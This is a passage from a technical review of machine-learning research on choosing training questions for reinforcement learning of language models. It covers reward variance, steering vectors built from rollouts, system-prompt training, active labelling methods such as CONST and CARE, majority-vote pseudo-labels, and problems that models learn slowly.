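where n is the number of rollouts and p̂ is the share that are right. The denominator is n times the estimated reward variance. With 64 rollouts, an even split gives v/16 and a single success gives about v, which is 16 times noisier. High reward variance therefore makes the contrast more precise, assuming that rollouts are independent and that right and wrong ones vary equally.

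Unwanted differences can remain even when the question is kept fixed. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that if a classifier's failures are mostly on one class, a vector built from its successes and failures will capture the label. Suppose a model often calls negative film reviews positive but rarely makes the opposite mistake. Most of its mixed groups will come from negative reviews, and their contrasts will all point from "positive" to "negative". Steering could then raise accuracy by correcting a bias towards one word, without improving the model's understanding of reviews. One remedy is to balance the successes and failures by class.

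### ROAST, step by step

Su, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, build steering vectors from a model's own rollouts. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample 8 or 64 rollouts, depending on the task, for each of 100 random training questions.
2. Use a verifier to split each question's rollouts into right and wrong.
3. Record the activations at the last token of each rollout, and subtract the wrong average from the right one.
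4. Rescale each question's difference to length 1.
5. Average these differences across questions and rescale the result to length 1.

The software then adds a multiple of this vector at the first token of a new response. It does this in every layer, with a separate vector for each layer, and the developer tunes the multiple for each task.

ROAST skips a zero-variance prompt if every rollout is right. If every rollout is wrong, it uses the reference answer as the right response, so the contrast no longer comes entirely from the model's own samples.

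The fourth step weights every question equally. A developer could instead average over every possible pair of one right and one wrong rollout, but this would weight questions by their reward variance, because each question has n²p̂(1 − p̂) pairs. With 64 rollouts, a question with 32 successes has 1,024 pairs, while one with a single success has 63. Equal weighting stops a few questions with many pairs or very large activations from dominating, but it also gives a noisy contrast from one lucky success as much influence as a precise one.

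Su and colleagues compared giving each question one vote with weighting questions by variance, on three models with 100 and 1,000 questions. One vote per question did better in four of the six comparisons, and the differences ranged from −0.7 to +0.9 points. These results give little sign that weighting by variance matters much here, but the two versions also handle large activations differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

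The table shows accuracy with vectors built from 100 questions. The averages cover six benchmarks, including sentiment, general knowledge and truthfulness.

| Model and test | No steering (%) | CAA (%) | ROAST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, average | 46.0 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, average | 67.4 | 61.6 | 68.8 |
| Gemma3-1B, average | 45.3 | 46.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 48.9 | 48.6 | 58.5 |
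| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.6 | 90.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH500 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 57.8 |

Each figure averages only two random seeds. The largest gain, on GSM8K with the smallest model, has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so the two runs were about 8 or 11 points apart, depending on the standard deviation formula. Both runs beat the unsteered model, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Another steering method, SADI, scored 56.3% on the same test.

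For Qwen3-8B, most of ROAST's lead over CAA on the six benchmarks comes from CAA making the model worse. On XNLI, a language-understanding benchmark, CAA lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 53.0%. This is surprising, because the researchers tuned CAA's strength over five values, and the lowest, 0.001, should have left the model almost unchanged. CAA may therefore be capable of better results.

A further experiment varied the source of the responses used to build the steering vector. On film reviews, Qwen3-0.6B scored 78.5% with a vector built from supplied answers. With vectors built from its own rollouts, it scored 82.7% using eight rollouts per question, 85.2% using 64 and 82.7% using 128. Without rescaling, the model scored 82.7% with the vector from its own rollouts, so rescaling contributes part of the gain.

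These results suggest that a model's own samples make better steering vectors than supplied text. They don't show that questions with high reward variance make better vectors than other questions, because the researchers chose their questions at random. They never compared, for example, questions the model gets right about half the time with questions it gets mostly right or mostly wrong. Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that a vector represents correctness. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) notes that steering a model to reflect more can raise accuracy even though the vector encodes reflection.

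### Ranking rollouts that are all wrong

A steering vector can also help with training. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, use one to create a signal for GRPO when every rollout in a group is wrong. Before training, they sample responses to the training prompts and subtract the average activation of the wrong ones from that of the right ones. During training, their method, SV-Rescue, measures how far each rollout's activations point in this direction over the second half of the response. It standardises these scores within the group to get z, and changes the advantage of wrong rollouts only:

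A = A_GRPO + 0.1 · z

When every answer in a group is wrong, A_GRPO is zero, so a rollout one standard deviation above the group's average gets an advantage of +0.1, and a rollout one standard deviation below it gets −0.1. Training therefore makes some wrong answers more likely, on the assumption that they resemble correct work. Groups in which every answer is right still provide no signal.

The vector pools rollouts from different questions, so it may include differences in topic. Standardising the scores within a group removes any part that is the same for every rollout, but it doesn't remove differences between rollouts that correlate with topic.

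The table shows test accuracy after plain GRPO and after GRPO with SV-Rescue. DeepScaleR contains hard maths problems and DeepCoder contains programming problems.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | DeepScaleR (%) | DeepCoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.7 → 78.4 | 40.2 → 41.8 | 14.0 → 16.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 → 91.0 | 52.3 → 54.1 | 37.2 → 35.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.8 → 84.5 | 36.7 → 38.9 | 21.1 → 21.1 |

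Accuracy rose in all six maths comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.7 points. The Llama model trained on GSM8K also improved on MATH-500, a separate test, from 26.6% to 32.0%. When the researchers replaced the vector with a random one of the same length, the two Qwen models did slightly worse on GSM8K than with plain GRPO, so the vector's direction seems to matter.

The evidence is weaker over several seeds. In three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, SV-Rescue raised average accuracy from 77.6% to 78.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9. RL-ZVP, the entropy-based method from Le and colleagues, reached 78.6% alone and 78.9% combined with SV-Rescue. SV-Rescue also changes the advantages of wrong rollouts in mixed groups, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from all-wrong groups.

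On code, SV-Rescue helped one model, hurt another and left the third unchanged. Chen and colleagues suggest that code needs a different correctness direction. Their clearest evidence comes from steering the model towards reference solutions during supervised fine-tuning. For programming problems, that direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.45 with the direction from failing programs to passing ones, so it pointed partly the wrong way (−1 would mean exactly opposite). Reference solutions differ from the model's own in style as well as correctness, but this doesn't explain SV-Rescue's mixed results on code, because SV-Rescue already contrasts right responses with wrong ones.

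### Agreement between examples

Steering needs a contrast within each example, but it works best when the contrasts from different examples agree. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) applied CAA to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 36 datasets, each about a different behaviour. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the alternative for about a third of the test questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets.

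To explain this variation, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each example's activation difference and the final steering vector. Datasets with higher similarity had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way. If the differences point in many directions, their average may describe few of the examples well.

ROAST already computes a similar measure. When every question's difference has length 1, the length of their average equals their mean cosine similarity with the steering vector. The average of two differences has length 1 if they point the same way, 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite. ROAST then rescales the average to length 1, which discards this information. A developer could record the length before rescaling, which takes little computation, and treat a low value as a warning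 that the vector may be unreliable.

Agreement also affects how much data a steering vector needs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that about 150 examples were enough for a stable vector on most of the datasets tested, and that vectors for more steerable behaviours stabilised with fewer.

The distance between the two sets of activations seems to be a less reliable guide. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the sets were farther apart relative to their spread. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation size and steering quality across 50 behaviours. The two studies used different measures, and widely scattered sets can overlap even when the distance between them is large. Even a clear separation may reflect something irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues trained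 models on a teacher's responses, the three cases with the clearest separation were all about code, and the main difference was between long reasoning and terse code. Their steering method improved none of the three.

### Steering with a system prompt

A system prompt steers a model through text. In *p1* (2026), Gao, Wang and colleagues train one model to write system prompts for another model, whose weights stay fixed. They score each prompt by how many questions the second model answers correctly with it, then use a version of GRPO to make the first model more likely to write prompts that score well.

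This changes which variance is useful. A right and a wrong response may both follow the same system prompt, so the difference between them reveals nothing about which system prompt is better. If the developer tests N system prompts on one question, with M responses each, the expected variance of their measured scores is

(N − 1)/N · mean[p_n(1 − p_n)]/M + Var(p_n)

where p_n is the pass rate with system prompt n. The first term is noise from sampling responses, which shrinks as M grows. The second is the signal, the real difference between system prompts.

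The table applies the formula to two invented questions, with 16 system prompts and 16 responses for each.

| Pass rates with the 16 system prompts | Reward variance over all responses | Noise | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 with every one | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 0.2 with eight, 0.8 with eight | 0.25 | 0.009 | 0.09 |

A filter based on overall reward variance would rate these questions equally, but only the second can show which system prompts are better.

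Adding questions reduces the noise but can also weaken the signal. Suppose system prompts with a pass rate of 0.2 on the second question have 0.8 on the third, and vice versa. Every system prompt then averages 0.5 across the two questions. Gao and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio fell as they added AIME problems, even with a fixed number of responses per problem. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the ratio stayed constant because a system prompt that helped with one question tended to help with others.

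The p1 method estimates the total variance for each small set of questions, subtracts the estimated noise, and trains on the set with the strongest signal. The next table shows the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with system prompts trained on problems from the 2024 AIME.

| Training problems | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.0 | 54.4 |
| All 30 | 47.2 | 54.6 |
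| Four chosen by p1 | 48.2 | 55.7 |
| Two chosen by p1, first pair | 54.0 | 62.2 |
| Two chosen by p1, second pair | 50.1 | 57.2 |
| One chosen by p1, two separate runs | 47.8 and 45.0 | 55.2 and 51.3 |

Training on all 30 problems had almost no effect, while training on the best pair added 7 to 8 points. The resulting system prompt told the model to write out its unedited thoughts, including doubts, dead ends and backtracking. The prompt also helped a 30-billion-parameter model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model benefited much less, and its best pair raised its AIME 2025 score from 35.6% to 37.0%.

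The comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen pair, so it can't separate the effect of choosing by variance from the effect of using only two problems. A smaller experiment provides more direct support. When the researchers trained on ten AIME problems one at a time, the score on the training problem rose more when that problem had a stronger signal. A larger gain there doesn't guarantee better results on new problems, as the single-problem runs in the table show.

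On IFBench, training on selected questions gave worse results than training on all 64. The same 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.0% before training and 39.5% after training on the full set, but 37.4% with 16 selected questions, 35.7% with four and 35.4% with one. The smaller sets produced larger gains on the training questions, which suggests overfitting. Since the full set already had a clear signal, discarding questions mainly removed variety.

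## Can disagreement show which questions people should label?

Most of the methods described so far need a verifier or a reward model to score the samples. A developer with a new set of medical or financial questions may have neither, and the experts who could supply the right answers may have time for only a few hundred questions. Without scores, the developer can't compute pass rates or reward variance, and has to choose questions for the experts by comparing the model's answers with one another, much as query by committee compared the answers of several models.

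### Counting votes without an answer key

If each rollout counts as a vote for its final answer, the entropy of the answers becomes the vote entropy. For eight rollouts, it comes to:

- eight identical answers: −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits
- four votes each for two answers: −2 × 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit
- eight different answers: −8 × 0.125 × log₂ 0.125 = 3 bits

A developer who labels the questions with the highest vote entropy would start with the one that got eight different answers, even though an even split can have more reward variance, as the answers about the divisors of 360 showed. At most one of the eight answers is right, and there may be none because the question is too hard for the model. If none is right, every advantage would still be zero after labeling.

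When a model gives the same answer eight times, that answer is usually more likely to be right. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. But a model can also repeat a wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely response is wrong and 15 further random samples all mean the same thing. A question that produces such an error has a vote entropy of zero, so ranking questions by disagreement would put it among the last that a person sees.

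How much this matters depends on what the label is for. A developer could correct the mistake by putting a worked solution in a prompt or using it for supervised fine-tuning. The right answer alone would give GRPO no training signal, because all the rollouts would score 0.

### Active-Prompt

An early method used people's labels in prompts, where a question can help even if the model never solves it. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, proposed Active-Prompt, which chooses the worked examples that a model reads before each new question. The model's weights don't change. The method has four steps:

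1. Sample ten answers to each of up to 1,000 unlabelled questions.
2. Rank the questions by disagreement or by vote entropy.
3. Have a person write out the reasoning and the answer for the top four to eight.
4. Put these solutions in front of every test question, sample 40 answers and take the most common.

Disagreement here is the number of different answers divided by the number of samples. It is cruder than entropy because it ignores how often each answer appears. A nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split of ten samples both score 0.2, while their entropies are 0.47 bits and 1 bit.

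The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of reasoning questions. The standard examples came from earlier research.

| Model | Standard examples (%) | Random questions (%) | Most disagreement (%) | Highest entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 67.9 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 81.6 |

Choosing questions by entropy beat choosing them at random by 3.5 points with one model and 2.2 with the other. With text-davinci-002, writing new solutions for randomly chosen questions had already added 3.9 points.

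Two other measures did worse. Asking the model how confident it was didn't work because the model was overconfident. Choosing questions by the numerical variance of the answers, which depends on how far apart the numbers are, gave 75.2% accuracy on GSM8K, below the 78.6% for random questions. Results also depended on who wrote the solutions. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, solutions by two annotators gave 58.3% and 57.5%, while random selection in the main experiment gave 65.5%.

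### How CONST chooses eight questions

Disagreement has been less successful in choosing questions for reinforcement learning. In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that classic active-learning strategies failed to beat random selection in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They attribute this to the strategies' use of only the model's own uncertainty. Their alternative also considers how well that uncertainty matches an objective measure of uncertainty. Using 30% of the data, it performed as well as training on the full dataset.

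*Sample Lottery* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger reduction in labeling. Its method, CONST, picks four or eight questions from a pool of 2,048, and only those questions need labels for training. CONST collects 40 answers to each question in two ways.

The first 20 answers come from a single response. The software cuts the response's reasoning at 20 evenly spaced points and asks the model to answer immediately from each partial version. In one example, the model had to find the number of sophomores in a school. It answered 173 after a quarter of the reasoning, 73 after half and 1,000 after three quarters, and reached the correct answer, 300, only at the end. Xiao and colleagues call these changes procedural volatility and interpret them as a sign of fragile understanding. The changes may also reflect how hard it is to answer before finishing the calculation.

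The other 20 answers come from ordinary repeated sampling. The researchers call differences among these answers outcome volatility, which is the same as answer disagreement.

CONST then estimates how many of the 40 answers are plausible, using a technique called conformal prediction. Each distinct answer gets a score:

score = −(share of the 40 votes) + 0.02 × (vote entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1)

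A low score means the model favours that answer. To set a threshold, the researchers take 1,024 other questions with known answers and find the score that 90% of the right answers don't exceed. For a new question, the prediction set contains every answer that scores at or below this threshold. If the new questions resemble the 1,024 used to set the threshold, the set should contain the right answer about 90% of the time.

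One vote changes the score by 0.025, while the entropy term can change it by at most 0.02. The prediction set therefore depends almost entirely on how many votes each answer has, and entropy matters only when an answer's vote count is exactly at the cut-off. The table shows the results for a hypothetical threshold that admits answers with at least five votes.

| Votes among 40 answers | Vote entropy (bits) | Answers in the prediction set |
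|---|---|---|
| All for one answer | 0 | 1 |
| 20 each for two answers | 1 | 2 |
| 8 each for five answers | 2.3 | 5 |
| 1 each for 40 answers | 5.3 | 0 |

CONST selects questions with large prediction sets. It would choose the question with five competing answers, while vote entropy would choose the one with 40 scattered guesses. This advantage disappears if the model is too weak for the calibration questions. When the right answer isn't among the 40 sampled answers, CONST sets the right answer's score to infinity. If this happens for more than a tenth of the calibration questions, the threshold also becomes infinite and every answer enters the set. CONST would then only count distinct answers, as Active-Prompt does.

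Finally, the software groups the questions by text similarity, with one cluster for each available label, and picks the question with the largest prediction set from each cluster. People answer these questions, and GRPO trains the model on them repeatedly.

### Do eight labels match two thousand?

The next table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks, with eight labelled questions in the middle three columns.

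| Model | Before training (%) | Random (%) | Highest vote entropy (%) | CONST (%) | All 2,048 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 | 22.3 | 21.8 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.2 | 46.1 | 45.6 | 48.1 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.8 | 41.1 | 38.2 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.1 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 54.9 | 55.0 |

CONST came within about one point of full-data training on every model using 0.4% of the labels. Vote entropy did worse than random selection on every model.

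Training on eight random questions produced 86% of the full-data gain for the DeepSeek model and 83% for the smaller Qwen model, but only 28% for Llama. A model can hardly learn much mathematics from eight questions, so training probably brings out abilities it already has. The tests also cut off responses at 3,072 tokens, so a model that writes long solutions could score higher just by learning to finish within the limit.

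The 0.4% figure excludes the 1,024 labelled questions used to set the threshold. Using only 256 lowered Llama's accuracy from 28.3% to 24.9%. Calibrating on MMLU, an existing labelled benchmark, lowered accuracy only slightly, so a developer who already has a suitable dataset can avoid most of the labelling. A developer who had to label the calibration questions would need 1,032 labels, about half as many as for the full set, and could also train on them.

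Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, using Llama and eight labels.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 28.3 |
| Without answers from truncated reasoning | 26.4 |
| Without answers from repeated sampling | 23.0 |
| Without clustering | 25.5 |
| Highest vote entropy in each cluster | 23.3 |
| Random question in each cluster | 23.0 |

Outcome disagreement contributed the most. Removing the repeated samples lowered the score by 5.3 points and left CONST no better than a random choice within each cluster, while removing the truncated answers lowered it by 1.9. But disagreement was useful only after conformal prediction turned it into a count of plausible answers. Using the entropy of the same 40 answers for ranking beat chance by only 0.3 points.

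With so few questions, which ones are chosen can make a large difference. A baseline that picked questions whose most common answer had a low share of the votes scored 25.9%, about four points higher than picking by vote entropy, although both methods measure disagreement among final answers. Each result is the average of three repetitions.

Choosing training questions by vote entropy did the most harm on university science questions, which are further from the training data. Llama scored 16.6% on questions from three courses before training, 10.7% after training on the highest-entropy questions and 22.4% after training with CONST. Xiao and colleagues suggest that high entropy on such hard material means the model is totally confused rather than ready to learn it.

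The theorem doesn't explain why CONST picks good questions. It assumes that the chosen questions give nearly the same gradient as the full dataset throughout training, and a method that guaranteed this would already have solved the selection problem.

### Using the majority vote as a label

CONST trains only on questions that people label. A developer can also train on the unlabeled questions by treating the model's most common answer to each one as correct. This answer is called a majority-vote pseudo-label, and TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) is the best-known method that uses it.

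Training a model on its own most common answer works when its errors are scattered, because the right answer can then win with a modest share of the votes, but it fails when many rollouts share the same error. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. In a vote among nine rollouts, the right answer wins 27% of the time, so most updates reinforce the wrong one. If these updates lower the right answer's probability to 30%, it wins only 10% of the time, and later updates reinforce the error even more often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

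More votes don't solve this problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger groups of rollouts made training more stable, because the majority answer depended less on chance. But when a model's most likely answer is wrong, a larger group also selects it more reliably. When a small Qwen model trained on its own votes for problems from the 2025 AIME, nearly all of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The share of rollouts giving the most common answer still rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. By then, vote entropy would have been too low to show that these problems needed labels from people.

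Weak majorities cause a different problem, which *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) traces to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight rollouts agree and the other six all give different answers, the pair's answer becomes the pseudo-label and each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73. If seven agree, each of the seven gets only +0.38. The least reliable pseudo-labels can therefore produce the largest updates per rollout. The paper proposes rewarding an answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead.

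Disagreement between samples doesn't reveal when a strong majority is wrong. Some methods add a trained verifier as a second check, but *TRUER* warns that the verifier can learn the same mistakes if its training examples also come from majority votes.

### Labelling where the majority misleads

People's labels can stop a model from reinforcing its own mistakes if they go to the questions where training on the majority vote would do the most harm. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that wrong votes were causing training to fail. Models trained on majority votes improved briefly and then quickly got worse, but training remained stable when the researchers used an answer key to remove the questions with wrong majorities.

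They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the update. If A contains the advantages of a group's rollouts under the true label and Ã contains those under the majority vote, the corrective advantage gap (CAG) is

CAG = ‖A − Ã‖

the length of the difference between the two lists. The table applies it to the question about the divisors of 360, where the right answer is 24.

| Answers in the group | Vote entropy (bits) | CAG |
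|---|---|---|
| 24 eight times | 0 | 0 |
| 12 eight times | 0 | 0 |
| 24 five times, 12 three times | 0.95 | 0 |
| 12 five times, 24 three times | 0.95 | 5.66 |
| 12 four times, four different wrong answers | 2 | 2.83 |

The two groups that split five to three have the same vote entropy, and no measure based only on the votes can distinguish them. In one, the majority is right and a label would change nothing. In the other, the majority is wrong, every advantage has the wrong sign, and CAG is as high as it can be for eight rollouts.

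CAG is also zero when all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, since GRPO would make no update with either label. It therefore measures how much a label would improve the current training step, and choosing questions by CAG still leaves confidently wrong answers uncorrected.

Computing CAG requires the right answer, so a method called CARE predicts CAG instead. One small network uses the model's internal activations, the lengths of the responses and the distribution of votes to estimate the probability that the majority answer is right. CARE trains the model on the majority answer for the questions where this probability is highest. For the other questions, a second network predicts how many of the minority answers are right, which determines CAG if the majority is wrong. People label the questions with the highest predicted CAG, and CARE discards the rest. Both networks learn from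 the labels as they arrive.

The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for three Qwen3 models. In the four middle rows, people label 20% of the questions.

| How the questions get labels | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| People label random questions | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| People label the highest vote entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
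| People label the highest true CAG | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| People label everything | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing questions by vote entropy worked about as well as choosing them at random, and neither was clearly better than using no human labels. CARE achieved most of the gain from full labelling for the smallest and largest models, and a little over half of it for the 4-billion-parameter model. On puzzles about knights and knaves, the smallest model scored 4.1% with vote entropy, 6.4% with random selection and 21.0% with CARE, compared with 20.9% with full labelling.

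Choosing better questions to label explains only part of CARE's lead. The other methods in the table trained on the majority vote for every unlabelled question, even when that vote was wrong, while CARE dropped most of the doubtful questions. This explains how it could beat selection by the true CAG. The other methods all improved when trained on their labelled questions alone, without the remaining 80% of the data.

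### Combining labels with reliable votes

*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) takes a more favourable view of unlabelled data. Its method, PivotTrace, sorts questions by how uncertain the model seems in a single response, which it measures by counting "pivots". These are tokens that the model keeps attending to much later in its reasoning, and they often mark places where it changed course. People label the questions with the most pivots, the model trains on its own majority votes for those in the middle, and the software discards those with the fewest. The cut-offs come from 100 labelled test questions.

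The main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 14,000 maths questions. PivotTrace selected 29.3% of them for labelling, and the paper describes these selected questions as lying at the model's "knowledge frontier".

| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The labelled 29.3% only | 47.6 |
| The labelled 29.3%, and majority votes for all other questions | 48.9 |
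| The labelled 29.3%, and majority votes for the middle group only | 49.5 |
| All questions labelled | 49.2 |

Training on the labelled questions alone gave the worst result, even though these were the questions where the model most needed a person's answer. The paper attributes this to having fewer questions and to sparse rewards, because the model rarely solved them. The majority vote was right for only about 10% of the selected questions. At a pass rate of 0.1, for example, 43% of groups of eight answers would contain no right answer.

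Majority votes helped here because most of the questions with wrong majorities were in the labelled set. The vote was right on 79% of the remaining questions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, selecting by vote entropy left many more wrong majorities in the training data. Whether unlabelled questions help therefore seems to depend on how well the developer can tell reliable votes from unreliable ones.

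The paper's theory does not account for sparse rewards. Its proof assumes that accuracy rises at a rate proportional to the share of answers still wrong, which implies that questions with lower pass rates are more useful and that learning is fastest when the model never succeeds. But GRPO's expected update is zero when the pass rate is zero.

One baseline chose the questions where eight samples agreed least. It gave 47.0% when the model trained on all the data, and 47.9% when training left out the questions with the most agreement. With the same number of labels, random selection gave 46.3% and 46.4%. On three benchmarks outside maths, disagreement did slightly worse than random selection in both settings. Ranking the questions by disagreement took 255 minutes, compared with 57 for PivotTrace.

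The researchers also reran CONST with about 4,000 labels. It scored 47.4%, 2.1 points below PivotTrace and 1.8 below full labelling. But CONST trains only on labelled questions, and PivotTrace scored 47.6% when it did the same. The two methods seem to have chosen about equally useful questions to label, and nearly all of PivotTrace's lead came from also training on the unlabelled ones.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DE-Venus*, built this division into a general training system that can have people label a question, use the model's own signals or leave the question out. In a business application with a fixed budget of 500 human labels, accounting for the reliability of the model's own signals raised the main score by up to 14 points by making better use of the unlabelled questions.

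## When do samples disagree for reasons that training cannot use?

Choosing prompts by reward variance helps only if the measured variance comes from something the model can learn. It may instead come from luck in a small sample, from a verifier that accepts wrong answers, or from guessing. Even when the variance is real, the model improves slowly on some prompts.

### Errors in estimated pass rates

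A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 usually fails all eight rollouts, so eight failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve it. Even a prompt with a pass rate of 0.31 fails all eight about 5% of the time. Estimates in the middle of the range are also rough, with a standard deviation of 0.18 for eight rollouts at a true pass rate of 0.5.

Estimates of reward variance are slightly low on average, but this bias lowers every prompt's expected estimate by the same proportion, so it doesn't favour one prompt over another. Random error is a bigger problem, because a developer who picks the prompts with the highest estimates tends to pick ones whose estimates are too high by chance.

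Suppose a pool has 900 prompts with a true pass rate of 0.1 and 100 with a true pass rate of 0.5. The developer samples eight rollouts for each and keeps the prompts with three to five right answers. On average, this keeps 71 of the prompts at 0.5 and 34 of those at 0.1, so about a third of the selection is hard prompts kept by chance. The estimated variance of each hard prompt's results is at least 0.234, but the true variance is 0.09. With 32 rollouts per prompt and the same limits on the share of right answers (12 to 20 of 32), the developer would keep about 89 of the prompts at 0.5 and almost certainly none of the others, but sampling would take four times as much compute.

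Luck matters less when the developer trains on the same rollouts used for selection, as LILO does. A lucky group still contains both right and wrong answers, and the difference between them points in the same direction on average, however many of each there are. If the developer samples new rollouts instead, many of the new groups from a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 will contain no right answer. Methods that predict pass rates can reduce this problem by combining evidence from several steps or prompts.

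Mixed groups also misrepresent how difficult a prompt is. At a pass rate of 0.05, the average share of right answers in mixed groups of eight is 0.15, three times the true rate. GRPO uses this share as its baseline, so the advantages in these groups are too low on average before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note this bias against hard prompts and the opposite bias on easy ones.

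### Prompts that succeed but barely improve

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that a model sometimes solves but doesn't seem to learn. They trained three small models on maths problems with GRPO and dynamic sampling, and looked at the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called one of these problems unlearnable if the model got it right at least once during training but still solved it in less than 10% of 32 attempts at the end.

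Each model was trained three times. The table shows the results for the hard problems. The last column covers the rest of these problems, which must have been learnable in some runs and unlearnable in others.

| Model | Unlearnable in every run (%) | Learnable in every run (%) | No right answer in at least one run (%) | Varied between runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2 | 25.6 | 23.5 | 20.7 |
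| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9 | 31.6 | 37.7 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 14.2 | 47.2 | 21.9 |

Chen and colleagues then tested several explanations, mainly on the smallest model. To test whether right answers were too rare, they gave each problem exactly one right and seven wrong rollouts per update, reusing stored right answers where necessary. This slowed learning on the learnable problems, but the gap remained. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 rollouts for each, didn't raise their reward meaningfully. Supervised fine-tuning on right answers from a larger model improved performance on the other problems but not on these. Loosening GRPO's limits on how far an update can change a token's probability made no difference, and neither did removing the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

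The researchers concluded that the model represents unlearnable problems poorly. For each problem, they averaged the gradients of the right answers, then measured how similar this average was to the averages for other problems. Unlearnable problems had unusually low similarity to the rest, which suggests that practice on other problems would help little with them. The researchers also had GPT-5 write similar problems and split the originals into subproblems for practice. The model learned the subproblems well but improved little on the originals.

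Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, training it five times on 1,023 problems. Average reward per 100 training steps rose by 0.042 on the problems that Chen and colleagues had labelled unlearnable, 0.112 on the learnable problems and 0.380 on the easy ones. The model was therefore learning the "unlearnable" problems, at a little over a third of its rate on the learnable ones.

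The two set-ups differ. Chakma and colleagues cut off responses at 1,024 tokens instead of 5,120 and used smaller batches. Some of the improvement may also be regression to the mean, since Chen and colleagues had chosen problems that did badly in their own runs. Even so, both experiments showed a clear difference in speed between the two groups.

### Which problems are unlearnable?

The list of unlearnable problems was much less stable than the difference in speed. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 problems that the model solved in at most 10% of 128 attempts. They applied the original rule across their five runs, dropping a problem if any run never produced a right answer to it, which left 74 problems. Dropping a problem only if no run produced a right answer left 228. Lists based on single runs had 145 to 150 problems.

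Adding more runs doesn't fix this, because each one gives a problem another chance to drop out. With 32 attempts per run, a problem counts as hard if at most three are right. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.1 meets this condition 60% of the time in one run, but only 8% of the time in all five. The remaining problems mostly have pass rates close to zero, and the other half of the rule then removes many of them because they never earned a reward. Of the 218 problems it removed, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts.

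The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 128-attempt results to find out how many attempts a reliable list needs. They measured agreement between two lists as the number of problems on both divided by the number on at least one. The last column expresses this as the share of each list that is also on the other, assuming the lists are equally long.

| Attempts per problem | Predicted agreement | Share of each list on the other (%) |
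|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 77 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84 |
| About 40 | 0.80 | 89 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 | 95 |
| 2,111 (projected) | 0.95 | 97 |

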